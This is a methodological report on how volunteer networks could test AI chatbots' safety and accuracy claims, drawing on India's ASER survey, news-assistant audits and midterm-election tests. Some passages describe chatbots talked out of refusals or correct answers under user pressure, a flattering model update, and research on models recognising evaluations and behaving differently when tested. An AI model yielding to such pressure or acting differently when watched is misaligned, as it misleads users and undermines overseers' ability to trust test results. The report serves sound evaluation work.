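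### Substitutes for a census of use

ASER Centre can start its sampling from the census, but nobody outside the developers has a list of everything people ask chatbots. Each available substitute leaves something out.

| Substitute | Main strength | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Usage studies published by developers | Cover a great many conversations | The developer chooses the categories and which users to count |
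| Donated conversations | Contain real wording and long exchanges | Donors differ from other users and may hold back private chats |
| Expert lists | Include rare but serious cases | Reflect what experts expect, not how often it happens |
| Lists built from public records | Let outsiders draw a random sample | Leave out anything the records don't cover |

A developer's usage study would be the best guide to which kinds of conversation are common, but it would be least useful on sensitive subjects, because the developer might group many different conversations under one heading or leave out children's accounts. Donated conversations would help testers write realistic scripts. But a teenager who has told a chatbot about self-harm is probably among the least likely to donate the transcript, so donations would make such conversations look rarer than they are.

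Experts can fill that gap, though their lists tend to be short. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists score more than 3,000 replies for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, and almost half had at least one significant problem. According to Popular Information, the study used 30 core questions chosen to resemble common queries, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" With about 100 replies per question, even an ICC of only 0.1 would give a design effect of 10.9, and the 3,000 replies would provide about as much information as 275 replies to separate questions. The study is strong evidence about those 30 questions but weaker evidence about news questions in general.

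Public records give testers a real list to sample from. Stanford HAI's researchers could draw on everything the BBC services published that day, and the Open Data Institute built CitizenQuery-UK, a set of questions about British public services, entirely from open data. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that answer quality varied significantly, particularly on specialised or less common queries. A list of only the most popular questions would have missed much of this variation. This approach suits factual questions better than mental health, because no public record lists what teenagers say to chatbots in a crisis.

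Citizen-led assessments could eventually provide better data. Their volunteers already visit random samples of households, and the 2024 ASER survey estimated how many 14- to 16-year-olds had access to digital devices and could use them. Adding a few questions about what teenagers ask chatbots would be a fairly small step. Embarrassment and poor memory would make the answers less accurate, but the survey would not rely on teenagers who volunteered.

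The choice of list can greatly change the result for the same product. In Common Sense Media's test, ChatGPT for Teens named a crisis hotline in 3% of replies about depression and 58% of those about substance use. If nine in ten serious messages were about depression and the rest about substance use, the overall rate would be 8.5%. If the proportions were reversed, it would be 52.5%.

A network therefore should not describe its pass rate as the rate users experience unless it knows how common each situation is. Often it doesn't need to know, because it can report the results for each topic separately. For example, if a developer promises to alert parents when a teenager is in crisis, the promise covers both depression and substance use, and failing on either would break it.

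### Does 88% contradict a claim of 95%?

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot responds properly to 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis. A network writes 40 scripts, spread across the topics and wordings the claim covers, and runs each one 15 times. Of the 600 replies, 528 pass, which is 88%.

Replies to the same script tend to resemble one another, just as children from the same village do. If the ICC is 0.3, the calculation goes as follows:

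design effect = 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.3 = 5.2

effective sample = 600 ÷ 5.2 = about 115

standard error = √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 115) = about 0.03

The margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or ±5.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 94%. The claimed 95% lies outside this interval, so the result contradicts the claim.

A tester who ignored the grouping would divide by 600 instead of 115 and get a margin of ±2.6 points. The conclusion here would be the same, but it would change if 91% of the replies had passed. The correct interval would then run from about 86% to 96%, so the claim could still be true. The tester's interval would run from about 89% to 93%, and the network would wrongly accuse the developer.

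The conclusion also depends heavily on the ICC, and 0.3 was only an assumption. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) provides a rough check from a different field, in which AI models answered survey questions as 30 simulated people, 20 times per model. The ICC of the repeated answers ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across 31 models, with a median of 0.87. Survey answers from simulated people may well be steadier than replies to a distressed teenager, so the figure can't simply be carried over. But if the ICC in the example were 0.87, the effective sample would be only about 46, the interval would run from 79% to 97%, and the result would no longer contradict the claim. The result contradicts the claim only if the ICC is no higher than about 0.45.

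The network can calculate the standard error from its own results, without guessing the ICC. It can work out a pass rate for each of the 40 scripts and treat those 40 rates as the data. If their standard deviation is 19 points, the standard error of their average is 19 ÷ √40, or 3 points, the same as the ICC of 0.3 gave. This method accounts for the grouping automatically, and a volunteer can do it in a spreadsheet.

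More runs are a poor substitute for more scripts. The table keeps the ICC at 0.3 and the pass rate at 88%.

| Scripts | Runs of each | Replies | Effective sample | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 600 | 115 | ±5.9 points |
| 40 | 150 | 6,000 | 131 | ±5.6 points |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 273 | ±3.9 points |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 600 | ±2.6 points |

Making ten times as many runs of the same 40 scripts would hardly narrow the margin of error. Writing 600 scripts and running each once would give the narrowest margin, but clinicians would have to review all 600, and single runs can't show whether the product answers the same message consistently. About 120 scripts with five runs each is probably a sensible balance for a network with a modest budget.

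These margins cover only the random variation from drawing a sample. They don't include scoring errors, and they can't correct for a list of scripts that omits the situations in which the product does badly.

### When a test finds no failures

Some failures should be so rare that a sensible test may find none. A network that reports "no failures in 600 runs" still has to say how often the product might fail.

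If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

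With 600 independent runs, the upper bound would be 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%. But the runs in the example are not independent, so the effective sample is 115 and the bound is about 2.6%, or one failure in 38 conversations. That rate would be far too high for a product that millions of teenagers use.

Even this may be too optimistic. If every reply passes, the results have no variation from which to estimate the ICC, so the network would have to use an estimate from an earlier round. A cautious network would assume that all 15 runs of a script pass or fail together and count only the 40 scripts. The bound is then 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%.

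Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. With 15 runs per script and an ICC of 0.3, the network would need 15,600 runs across 1,040 scripts. If 300 volunteers shared the work, each would hold 52 conversations. That is a plausible workload, but writing and checking more than 1,000 good scripts would be a large job. Volunteers are much more likely to refute a claim that failures are very rare than to confirm it.

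### Measuring a rate or looking for the worst case

A tester who wants to find a rare failure can search for it deliberately instead of sampling. International Business Times UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes a study, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models eventually gave up correct answers about the climate when users challenged them. This is good evidence that persistent users can talk these models out of correct answers. It doesn't show a 100% failure rate in ordinary use, because most people who ask about the climate don't argue until the chatbot gives in.

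How strictly testers count repeated attempts can change a score just as much. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four similar questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. They scored 100% when one success among several attempts was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and similar questions. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

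All three scores are accurate, but they measure different things. A parent who wants to know how the chatbot will probably respond tonight needs the single-attempt rate, while someone relying on it for months needs to know whether it will ever fail. A product that passes 97% of the time has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in ten independent conversations. A network that compared its own worst-of-ten result with a developer's single-attempt rate would wrongly conclude that the two conflict.

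Hunting for failures makes sense when testing a claim that a product never does something, since one confirmed failure refutes it. It also makes sense for security, because attackers look for the weakest point and have no reason to send typical messages. But the share of hunting attempts that succeed mostly reflects how hard and how cleverly the testers tried. This is one reason the figure of 82% harmful replies in *Safety Not Found*, which comes from attempts to get around ChatGPT's safeguards, can't be a rate for ordinary users.

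The two kinds of testing can share volunteers as long as the network keeps the results separate. Hunters can suggest scripts for the next round, but a script chosen because it failed will tend to do better when rerun. If 1,000 scripts each fail 2% of the time, one run of each will produce about 20 failures. If the network reruns only those 20 scripts a month later, it will probably see no failures or one. The product will seem to have improved even if the developer has changed nothing, because those scripts were selected for failures that happened by chance.

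### Lasting differences and passing ones

Johnson and Parrado looked for the same effect in ASER's results. A rise in a state's score should mostly last if its children are reading better, but the score should fall back in the next survey if the rise came from a quirk in that year's survey. They adapted Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger's method for American school scores, which treats each result as the sum of a lasting part and a temporary part.

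In the simpler version of the method, the passing share of the variance in changes is −2 times the correlation between consecutive changes. If scores were pure noise around a fixed level, this correlation would be −0.5 and the passing share 100%. A correlation of −0.2 would give 40%. This version assumes that lasting changes in one year are unrelated to those in the next. That assumption fitted the district results fairly well but not the state results, so for the states Johnson and Parrado measured how quickly the correlation between scores weakened as the number of years between them grew.

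Most of the variance in state scores was persistent, but most of the variance in changes in district scores was temporary, especially in reading, where only 12% persisted. So when a district seems to have made great progress in reading, the gain is usually due mainly to chance in the survey. For Grade 5 reading, picking the top quarter of states by score would be about 75% accurate, while picking by improvement would be only about 50% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

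Some passing changes might have been real, for example if one year's third graders were stronger than the next year's. Johnson and Parrado checked whether a rise in Grade 3 scores led to a rise in Grade 5 scores two years later, when most of the same children would have reached that grade. It did not, for either reading or maths. A short-lived policy could also have produced a passing change, but they think this unlikely because Indian education policies usually last several years.

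Sampling accounted for only between a quarter and a ninth of the uncertainty in the state results. Johnson and Parrado conclude that a survey without any other errors could match ASER's precision with between a sixteenth and an eighty-first of its sample. This seems too optimistic. If the shares refer to variance, which is inversely proportional to sample size, the survey would need between a quarter and a ninth of the sample. Even then, closer supervision would improve ASER more than adding villages would, and the same may be true of volunteers testing AI.

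An AI testing network can estimate a product's score in one round more precisely than it can estimate the change in that score between two rounds. If each round uses 40 new scripts and has a margin of ±5.9 points, the margin for the change is √2 times as large, or ±8.4. A rise from 88% to 94% would be well within that margin.

Running the same scripts in both rounds would measure the change much more precisely, which is also why ASER returns to some of its villages. If every script kept its relative difficulty, the differences between scripts would cancel out and the margin of error for the change would shrink to about ±3 points. But a developer, unlike a village that ASER revisits, can prepare for the next round using the scripts it has already seen. A reasonable compromise is a rotating panel, in which the network keeps two-thirds of its scripts and replaces the rest each round.

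Rankings need even more restraint. If two products score 88% and 91% on separate sets of 40 scripts, the three-point difference has a margin of about ±8, so nobody can say which is better. ASER Centre doesn't rank states, although its state scores are fairly stable. A testing network could likewise publish each product's interval and call one product better than another only if the difference is clear. It should treat a sudden improvement as provisional until another round confirms it.

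## Recruiting, training and checking the testers

ASER Centre works hard to make all its local partners run the survey the same way, although Johnson and Parrado suspect that small differences remain. The *Annual Status of Education Report 2024* (ASER Centre, 2024) reports that 25,557 volunteers surveyed 17,997 villages under 988 trainers. Ten years earlier there were about 30,000 volunteers, and ASER's own teams had only about 70 people, ten of them in New Delhi, so most supervision has to come from people hired for a single survey.

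### Finding 25,000 volunteers

ASER Centre recruits volunteers through a partner in each district, such as a college, charity or youth club, that can supply enough people for 30 villages. The partner signs a memorandum listing its duties and Pratham's. ASER Centre's *Quality Control Framework* (2022) explains that before each new survey, staff check whether each previous partner supplied the promised number of volunteers, kept to the timetable and helped to repeat the survey in villages where the first attempt was poor.

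A testing network could recruit through universities, libraries, parents' associations and consumer groups. An institution can replace a volunteer who drops out, and it has a reputation to protect. An open call online would be quicker, but nobody vouches for the people who answer it, and the people most eager to test a chatbot may well already have strong views about it.

In 2024, ASER Centre partnered with government teacher-training colleges in about 227 of 605 districts and used their students as testers. These students were preparing to teach in the school system they were testing. ASER Centre considers this an advantage, because future teachers see for themselves what children can and can't read, and learn a simple test they can use later.

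It also means that in more than a third of districts the testers are not strictly independent of the government. The risk of biased scoring seems small, because the students don't choose the villages and ASER Centre publishes no results for individual villages or schools, so a generous mark benefits nobody in particular. But the arrangement may give state governments some leverage. ASER Centre negotiates some of these partnerships with a state's education council, which supplies students for most of the state's districts. A state that disliked its results could stop supplying students.

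The nearest equivalent in AI would be a computer science student who hopes to work for the developer, or a department that depends on its grants. If the network excluded everyone with such a tie, it would lose many of its most capable testers. It could instead record the ties, make sure that no connected institution is the only one testing a language or product, and have scorers without ties mark a sample of the same replies.

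### Three days of training

ASER Centre's *ASER Survey Training Guidelines* (2022) describes training in three tiers. The central team trains the state teams for about a week. The state teams train the district trainers, called Master Trainers, for five or six days, and the Master Trainers train the volunteers for two or three. On a three-day course, volunteers spend the first day in a classroom and the second practising in a nearby village, and take a quiz on the third. Trainers either drop volunteers who score below 70% or pair them with stronger ones.

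Instructions can easily change as they pass through so many people, so ASER Centre fixes the timetable, translates the manuals and makes future trainers give a practice lesson, which experienced staff assess. It also chooses Master Trainers much more carefully than volunteers. Candidates in 2014 took tests in language, maths and English, taught a practice session, carried out a mock survey and had an interview.

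Testers of AI products would have less procedure to learn, since they don't have to map a village or find every fifth house, but they would need to spend more of their training on scoring. The network should have each newcomer score a set of real replies whose scores experts have already agreed on, because a quiz about the rules can't show whether a volunteer scores well. The network could turn down people who often disagree with the experts, or give them other work.

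### Watching the survey and checking it afterwards

Volunteers work in pairs, usually over a weekend. Master Trainers go with the teams that did worst in training, one village a day, and correct mistakes on the spot. They telephone the other teams. A call centre in each state telephones the Master Trainers and enters their answers in a sheet that highlights problems. For example, if a trainer has checked only 10 of 15 survey booklets, the 10 turns red and someone from the state team calls to find out why.

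More checks follow once the volunteers have finished.

| Check | Who does it | How much they check |
|---|---|---|
| Desk | Master Trainers | The booklets from every village |
| Telephone | Master Trainers | At least 8 of the 20 households in every village, where families have given a number |
| Field | Master Trainers | At least 12 of the 30 villages, and 10 households in each |
| Cross-state | Staff from another state | At least 4 villages in each of 2 to 4 districts per state |
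| Data entry | Data-centre staff | Every fifth household |

If the visiting staff find one badly surveyed village among their four, they check four more. If they find another, ASER Centre orders further checks or repeats the survey in the whole district, and it drops data that it can't replace. External teams also observed training and fieldwork in selected states in 2008 and 2012, and other organisations revisited villages in nine states in 2014 to check the work.

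The rule of 12 villages in 30 implies a recheck rate of 40%. ASER Centre reports that Master Trainers watched about 28% of villages during the 2012 survey, and that staff have monitored or rechecked more than 40% "in recent years". ASER Centre's *Process documents* repeats the second figure. Neither page specifies the years or gives the share of rechecked villages that failed, which would be more informative.

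Even that share would overstate how common bad work is, because Master Trainers mostly revisit villages whose booklets or phone calls have raised doubts. This is a sensible way to find bad work, but a network that wants to publish an error rate for its own testers also needs to recheck a random sample and report those results separately.

The field recheck is also limited. The trainer confirms that the volunteers picked the right households, shows the children the test and asks whether they took it, but the framework doesn't tell the trainer to test their reading again. A recheck can therefore expose a team that invented its results, but probably not one that passed children too easily. This may be why small differences between partners persist despite the checks.

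An AI network could do better, because a second person can score the same reply. It would be harder to confirm that the conversation took place as the tester described. Testers could record their screens, and the network could compare a sample of the recordings with the results they submitted. Suppose a volunteer submits 50 conversations, including five made-up ones. Checking ten at random would catch at least one fake about 69% of the time, assuming the checker recognises it. Checking 20, which matches ASER's 40%, would catch at least one about 93% of the time.

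### The broadcasters' study

The closest existing counterpart in AI is a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. The EBU reports that 22 public broadcasters took part, across 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025 they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 core questions. 271 journalists scored 2,709 replies to these questions and 353 replies to questions that individual broadcasters had added, or about 11 replies each.

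Forty-five percent of the replies to the core questions had at least one significant issue, such as an error that could mislead the reader. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of replies, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its replies, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three.

The study tested the accuracy of news answers, not a developer's safety claim, so the 45% figure doesn't show that any company said something untrue. The study is more useful to a testing network as evidence that separate institutions can run one test in many languages within a few weeks.

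The study's quality checks were fairly thorough. The central team supplied written and video briefings, definitions, and examples of the difference between "some issues" and "significant issues". The journalists scored replies without being told which assistant had written them. Each broadcaster's project team then checked whether the evidence supported every significant issue its journalists had reported, and the central team reviewed the data again.

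These checks focused on problems already reported. They would have removed false alarms but missed most of the faults that journalists had overlooked, so they probably lowered the 45% figure. The published method doesn't mention two journalists scoring the same reply independently, and it gives no measure of rater agreement, so a low score for one country could mean that the assistants did worse in that language or that the newsroom was stricter. The EBU looked only briefly at differences between languages and left a proper comparison to later research.

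The broadcasters also had an interest in the result. AI assistants compete with them for audiences, and the report's foreword includes a call for more control over how assistants use their journalism. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between products fairer, but journalists could still have judged all four too harshly. The test also differed from ordinary use because each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block assistants from their websites lifted the blocks.

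Only the BBC has results from two rounds. The share of its replies with a significant issue fell from 51% in its own earlier study to 37%. Some of the improvement may have come from easier questions. The team had to choose questions further ahead because it was coordinating 22 organisations. As a result, fewer questions were about stories that were still changing, which are difficult for assistants.

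In a press release, the EBU (2025) said that the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, however, the EBU's case for holding AI companies to account still relied on the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). All the assistants have changed since then. The original report says that human review is hard to scale up, partly because identifying and checking each claim in a reply takes so long. Full Fact tests chatbots every day, but its first results covered only 22 questions.

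### Other ways to use many people

Organisations have also tried less structured ways of involving the public. Each produces something a testing network could use, though only one makes it easy to calculate a rate.

| Method | Who takes part | What it yields | Can it give a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public red-teaming | Anyone who attends or signs up | Examples of failures and ways to cause them | Only for attempts made at the event |
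| Community-written tests | People who know a language, place or subject | Questions and standards for a good answer | Yes, for the questions on the list |
| User reports | Customers who notice a problem and report it | Early warnings and unexpected failures | No, unless the share of problems reported is known |

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI, helped organise a red-teaming event at the DEF CON hackers' conference in Las Vegas in 2023, where more than 2,000 people tested language models from eight developers. In late 2024 it worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on a challenge in which participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in English and in their own languages.

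Such events can find failures that a small team of specialists would not think to look for, particularly in languages the specialists don't speak. But participants choose their own lines of attack and learn as they go, so their success rate depends heavily on who takes part. Organisers can compare products fairly by assigning participants at random and hiding the products' names, though the results would only show how well the products resist that crowd. An event also lasts a few days, while a developer may update its product every few weeks.

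Community-written tests let the people affected by an AI's answers choose the questions. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in AI, has supported work of this kind in India. A health worker there may know that a correct answer is useless because it recommends a food nobody in the district can buy. Once community members have written the questions and said what a good answer must contain, anyone can run the test repeatedly and calculate a pass rate for those questions.

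Researchers have proposed similar work in Africa, but local researchers may write the tasks for a test without controlling it. In Adan and colleagues' example, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks for an exercise that other countries led. A network that collects questions from its members should also let them run the test and publish their own results.

Reports from ordinary users don't require a test. Researchers use the term "aggregated individual reporting" for systems that collect many people's accounts of a problem and look for patterns, much as medicines regulators collect reports of side effects. Flaw reports, the subject of *FLARE-AI*, are far more useful if they include the date, the product and settings, and the full conversation, so that others can try to reproduce the problem.

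The number of reports is a poor measure of how common a problem is. Thirty reports of a missing alert would correspond to about 90 cases if one affected parent in three makes a report, but 3,000 if only one in 100 does. Many parents would never learn that an alert should have arrived, and news coverage could double the number of reports in a week even if the product hadn't changed.

User reports can still show a network where to test. If Hindi speakers make up 10% of a product's users but send 40% of the reports, either the product is worse in Hindi or Hindi speakers report problems more readily. The network can find out which by running the same scripts in Hindi and English.

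### What people add to automated testing

Software can send thousands of identically worded prompts overnight and record exactly when each reply arrived, but it is less useful for deciding what counts as a failure. When a Radio France tester asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a comedy segment from the station as though it were news and altered a quotation from it. A journalist at Radio France recognised the satire and saw that the reply spread false information under the station's name. An AI scorer could check for satire once someone had added it to the scoring guide, but a person who knew the station had to identify the problem first.

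Human judgement matters most where a reply can be accurate but still bad. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement. In the broadcasters' study, 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue apart from sourcing, compared with 40% of replies about whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator. Software could check the World Cup replies against an answer key, but a person has to judge whether a reply about Orbán describes the disagreement fairly.

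Volunteers also get other people interested. Villagers often gather to watch ASER's test, and some parents discover that their child is struggling. Similarly, parents who test a chatbot themselves may be more likely to act on the result than those who read a score produced by software. This is a good reason to involve people in some of the testing, but it doesn't justify having them type the same message 15 times.

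Software should run tests that use a fixed script and produce only text, provided it can reach the same product as ordinary users. People should run tests that depend on an app or a second device, such as a parent's phone, and conversations where the tester must respond to the chatbot. People should also write the scripts and have the final say on scores, even where an AI scorer does some of the sorting.

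If a test runs each of 120 scripts five times, software could do four of the runs and volunteers could do the fifth by hand, which would be two conversations each for 60 volunteers. If the manual results differed clearly from the automated ones, the network would know that something was wrong before it published. Having two people each spend three minutes scoring every one of the 600 replies would take 60 hours in total, or one hour per volunteer. Human scoring is practical at this size, at least for short replies that don't need fact-checking. It becomes a serious burden with tens of thousands of replies, or when each contains a dozen claims to look up.

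### Protecting testers from disturbing material

ASER's volunteers hear children read simple stories, but people who test a chatbot's response to suicide, abuse or violence may spend hours reading very unpleasant text. Those who have been through something similar may find it much harder than they expected. Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text to help make ChatGPT safer told journalists in 2023 that the work had done them lasting psychological harm. They saw far more of this text than a volunteer would, and they had more reason to continue because they needed the job.

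Automation can remove much of the exposure. Software can send the same fictional suicide note repeatedly, so there is little reason for a person to type it each time. People still have to read the replies, but the network can divide them up. With 60 scorers and two readings of each of 600 replies, each person would read 20 and could spread them over several days. An AI scorer could also pick out the most graphic replies so that only clinicians read them.

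Only adults should pose as a child in danger. Volunteers should choose their topics after seeing a mild example, and be able to stop at any point without giving a reason or losing reimbursement for their expenses. The network should have counselling arranged before testing starts, and a coordinator should contact volunteers afterwards instead of waiting for them to ask for help. ASER uses pairs mainly to get through the work in a village, but they would also be useful here because a partner may notice that someone is upset before they admit it.

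Some material creates legal risks as well as distress. A tester posing as a 13-year-old could receive sexual text that is illegal to keep in some countries, even as evidence. The network needs legal advice before it writes the script, and testers need clear instructions to end the conversation at the first sign of such a reply. If the lawyers can't find a safe way to run the test, volunteers should leave it to an official body.

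## Testing the product that people actually use

Even with good scripts and well-trained volunteers, a network can't check a developer's claim if it tests a different product from the one the claim describes. This mistake is easy to make because one product name can cover several models, interfaces and sets of instructions, and the developer can change any of them overnight.

### One name, several products

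| What testers may use | What many users have | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Developer interface | App or website | Instructions, filters, web search, alerts, information panels |
| Paid account | Free account | Model, message limits, time spent reasoning |
| Adult account | Teenager's account | Content rules, parental controls |
| New account | Months of history | Remembered details, alerts |
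| Last month's version | Today's version | Potentially anything |

The developer interface, or API, lets other companies' software send prompts directly to a model. Researchers like it because it is cheap and fast, but it usually leaves out the instructions and features that the developer adds in its own app.

Even a single account can give access to several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT routed each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and it moved free users who reached their message limit to a smaller one. Two volunteers who both recorded "GPT-5" could therefore have tested different models.

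A chatbot's answers may also depend on who is asking. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes work by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III on how chatbots answer different voters. The team says it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. Until there are firm conclusions, a network would do well to test with several kinds of account and report the results for each kind separately.

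Versions can also disappear quickly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The name in the app stayed the same. Anyone who measured flattery that weekend got an accurate result for that version, but it was gone before they could write up their findings.

Evaluators invited to test a model before its release may not get the version that the public will use. According to the Future of Life Institute, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested early snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google's evaluators had a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI supplied both early versions and final candidates of GPT-5. xAI says it released the same version that its evaluators tested in the last round, which makes their results much easier to apply to the product.

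### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025, a mismatch of this kind embarrassed Meta. On LMArena, a public leaderboard, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417, enough for second place, but disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released for download. LMArena said Meta had not followed the leaderboard's policy in the way it expected of developers. The released version ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it.

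The votes were real and the score was correct, but nobody could download the model that earned it. A safety score could mislead in the same way if a developer tested a cautious prototype and sold a version that complied with more harmful requests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers from Cohere and several universities, reported that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of the paper. Trying many variants can inflate the top score even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest result is usually partly due to luck. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average.

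### Seven chatbots and the midterms

A dispute over interfaces also followed a large test before the November 2026 US midterms. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group, to question ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The questions covered every candidate in 63 close races and the rules for voting.

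The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions, a public list that the chatbots' developers had no part in choosing. But these are search engine queries, and people may well write longer questions to a chatbot, with more detail about themselves.

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were inaccurate or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all subjects, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

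Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products answered equally often, the other four must have been wrong or out of date about 7% of the time on average. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

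The researchers also asked the chatbots four questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. On voting, 32% of the Spanish replies were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The test's questions based on political attacks covered only attacks on Democratic candidates, so they can't show whether chatbots treat the two parties alike.

### Anthropic's objection

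McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the results for NPR the day before the election. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), includes the companies' replies. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of their work through the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through that interface and on the web and found them similar.

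The objection is plausible, because Anthropic was changing the app at the time. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) describes a plan to use data from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, to answer questions on topics such as polling places. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), the feature was due later in October. Aciman also said that Anthropic had recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve how it responds to requests for voting advice. Testers who use the developer interface don't get the app's default instructions unless they add them.

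OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar plan for ChatGPT to display Democracy Works information when Americans ask how to vote. A test that collects only the text of the model's reply could miss this display.

The nonprofit's answer depends on its comparison, but neither its October report nor Bot Mutiny's summary gives the comparison's size or date. If it put 30 questions through each route and about a third of the answers were wrong, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly ±24 percentage points, so Claude could have been far more accurate on the web without the comparison showing it. With 300 questions per route, the margin would be about ±8 points. The date matters because a comparison made in early October could have been right that day and wrong once the new voting data arrived.

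Anthropic's reply that safeguards "may" have been inactive doesn't establish that the app gave better answers. The company could have put the same questions to Claude.ai and published the error rate.

A paired test could settle such an argument. Testers would send each question through both the developer interface and the app on the same day, and scorers would mark the answers without knowing which route produced them. Suppose that, out of 300 questions, 60 get a wrong answer only through the developer interface and 12 only in the app. If the route made no difference, those 72 disagreements should split into about 36 each way, and chance would typically shift that split by four or so. A count of 60 would be strong evidence that the developer interface made Claude look worse.

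Other tests make it unlikely that the interface explains every error chatbots made about the election. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate seat that was not on the ballot, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The partnerships with data providers did not prevent significant errors. But writing a complete guide is harder than answering one question about a deadline, so we can't infer from the Post's results how accurate Claude.ai was on the nonprofit's questions.

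Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (December 2026) says that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. The October test is weak evidence against that claim, partly because of the interface it used and partly because of when it ran. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that elections and voting made up about 0.51% of US Claude.ai conversations in a sample week. On Election Day the share was above 5%. A network checking the claim should therefore have tested the app in the last few days before the vote, when people relied on it most.

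A test can also miss how a product behaves if it stops after one question. In a small test by NPR, reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York, and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. The reporters then said they were in a hurry, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. OpenAI objected that few voters use ChatGPT this way. That is a fair point about how often such lists appear, but it doesn't justify a rule that stops applying when the user claims to be busy.

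### When a model recognises a test

Even when testers use the same app as the public, they may not see the model's normal behaviour. Models can often detect tests, an ability known as test recognition, and may then act differently. Similarly, a school that knows the inspection date can coach its pupils and keep the weakest at home, then go back to normal the next day.

The auditors in Madhya Pradesh avoided this problem by arriving unannounced. Surprise is less useful with AI, because the conversation itself can give the model clues that it is being tested, such as a fictional teenager who explains the whole crisis in a single well-organized paragraph.

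*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, measured how well models can tell tests from real conversations, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a score equivalent to picking out the test 83% of the time when shown one of each. Guessing would give 50%, and people managed 92%. The models were asked whether they were being tested, so the results don't establish that they think about it unprompted or behave any better when they spot a test.

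Anthropic looked at both questions in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. Researchers then suppressed some of the internal patterns associated with noticing a test, and unwanted behaviour became more common in some versions of the experiment. This result is better evidence than the model's remarks, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

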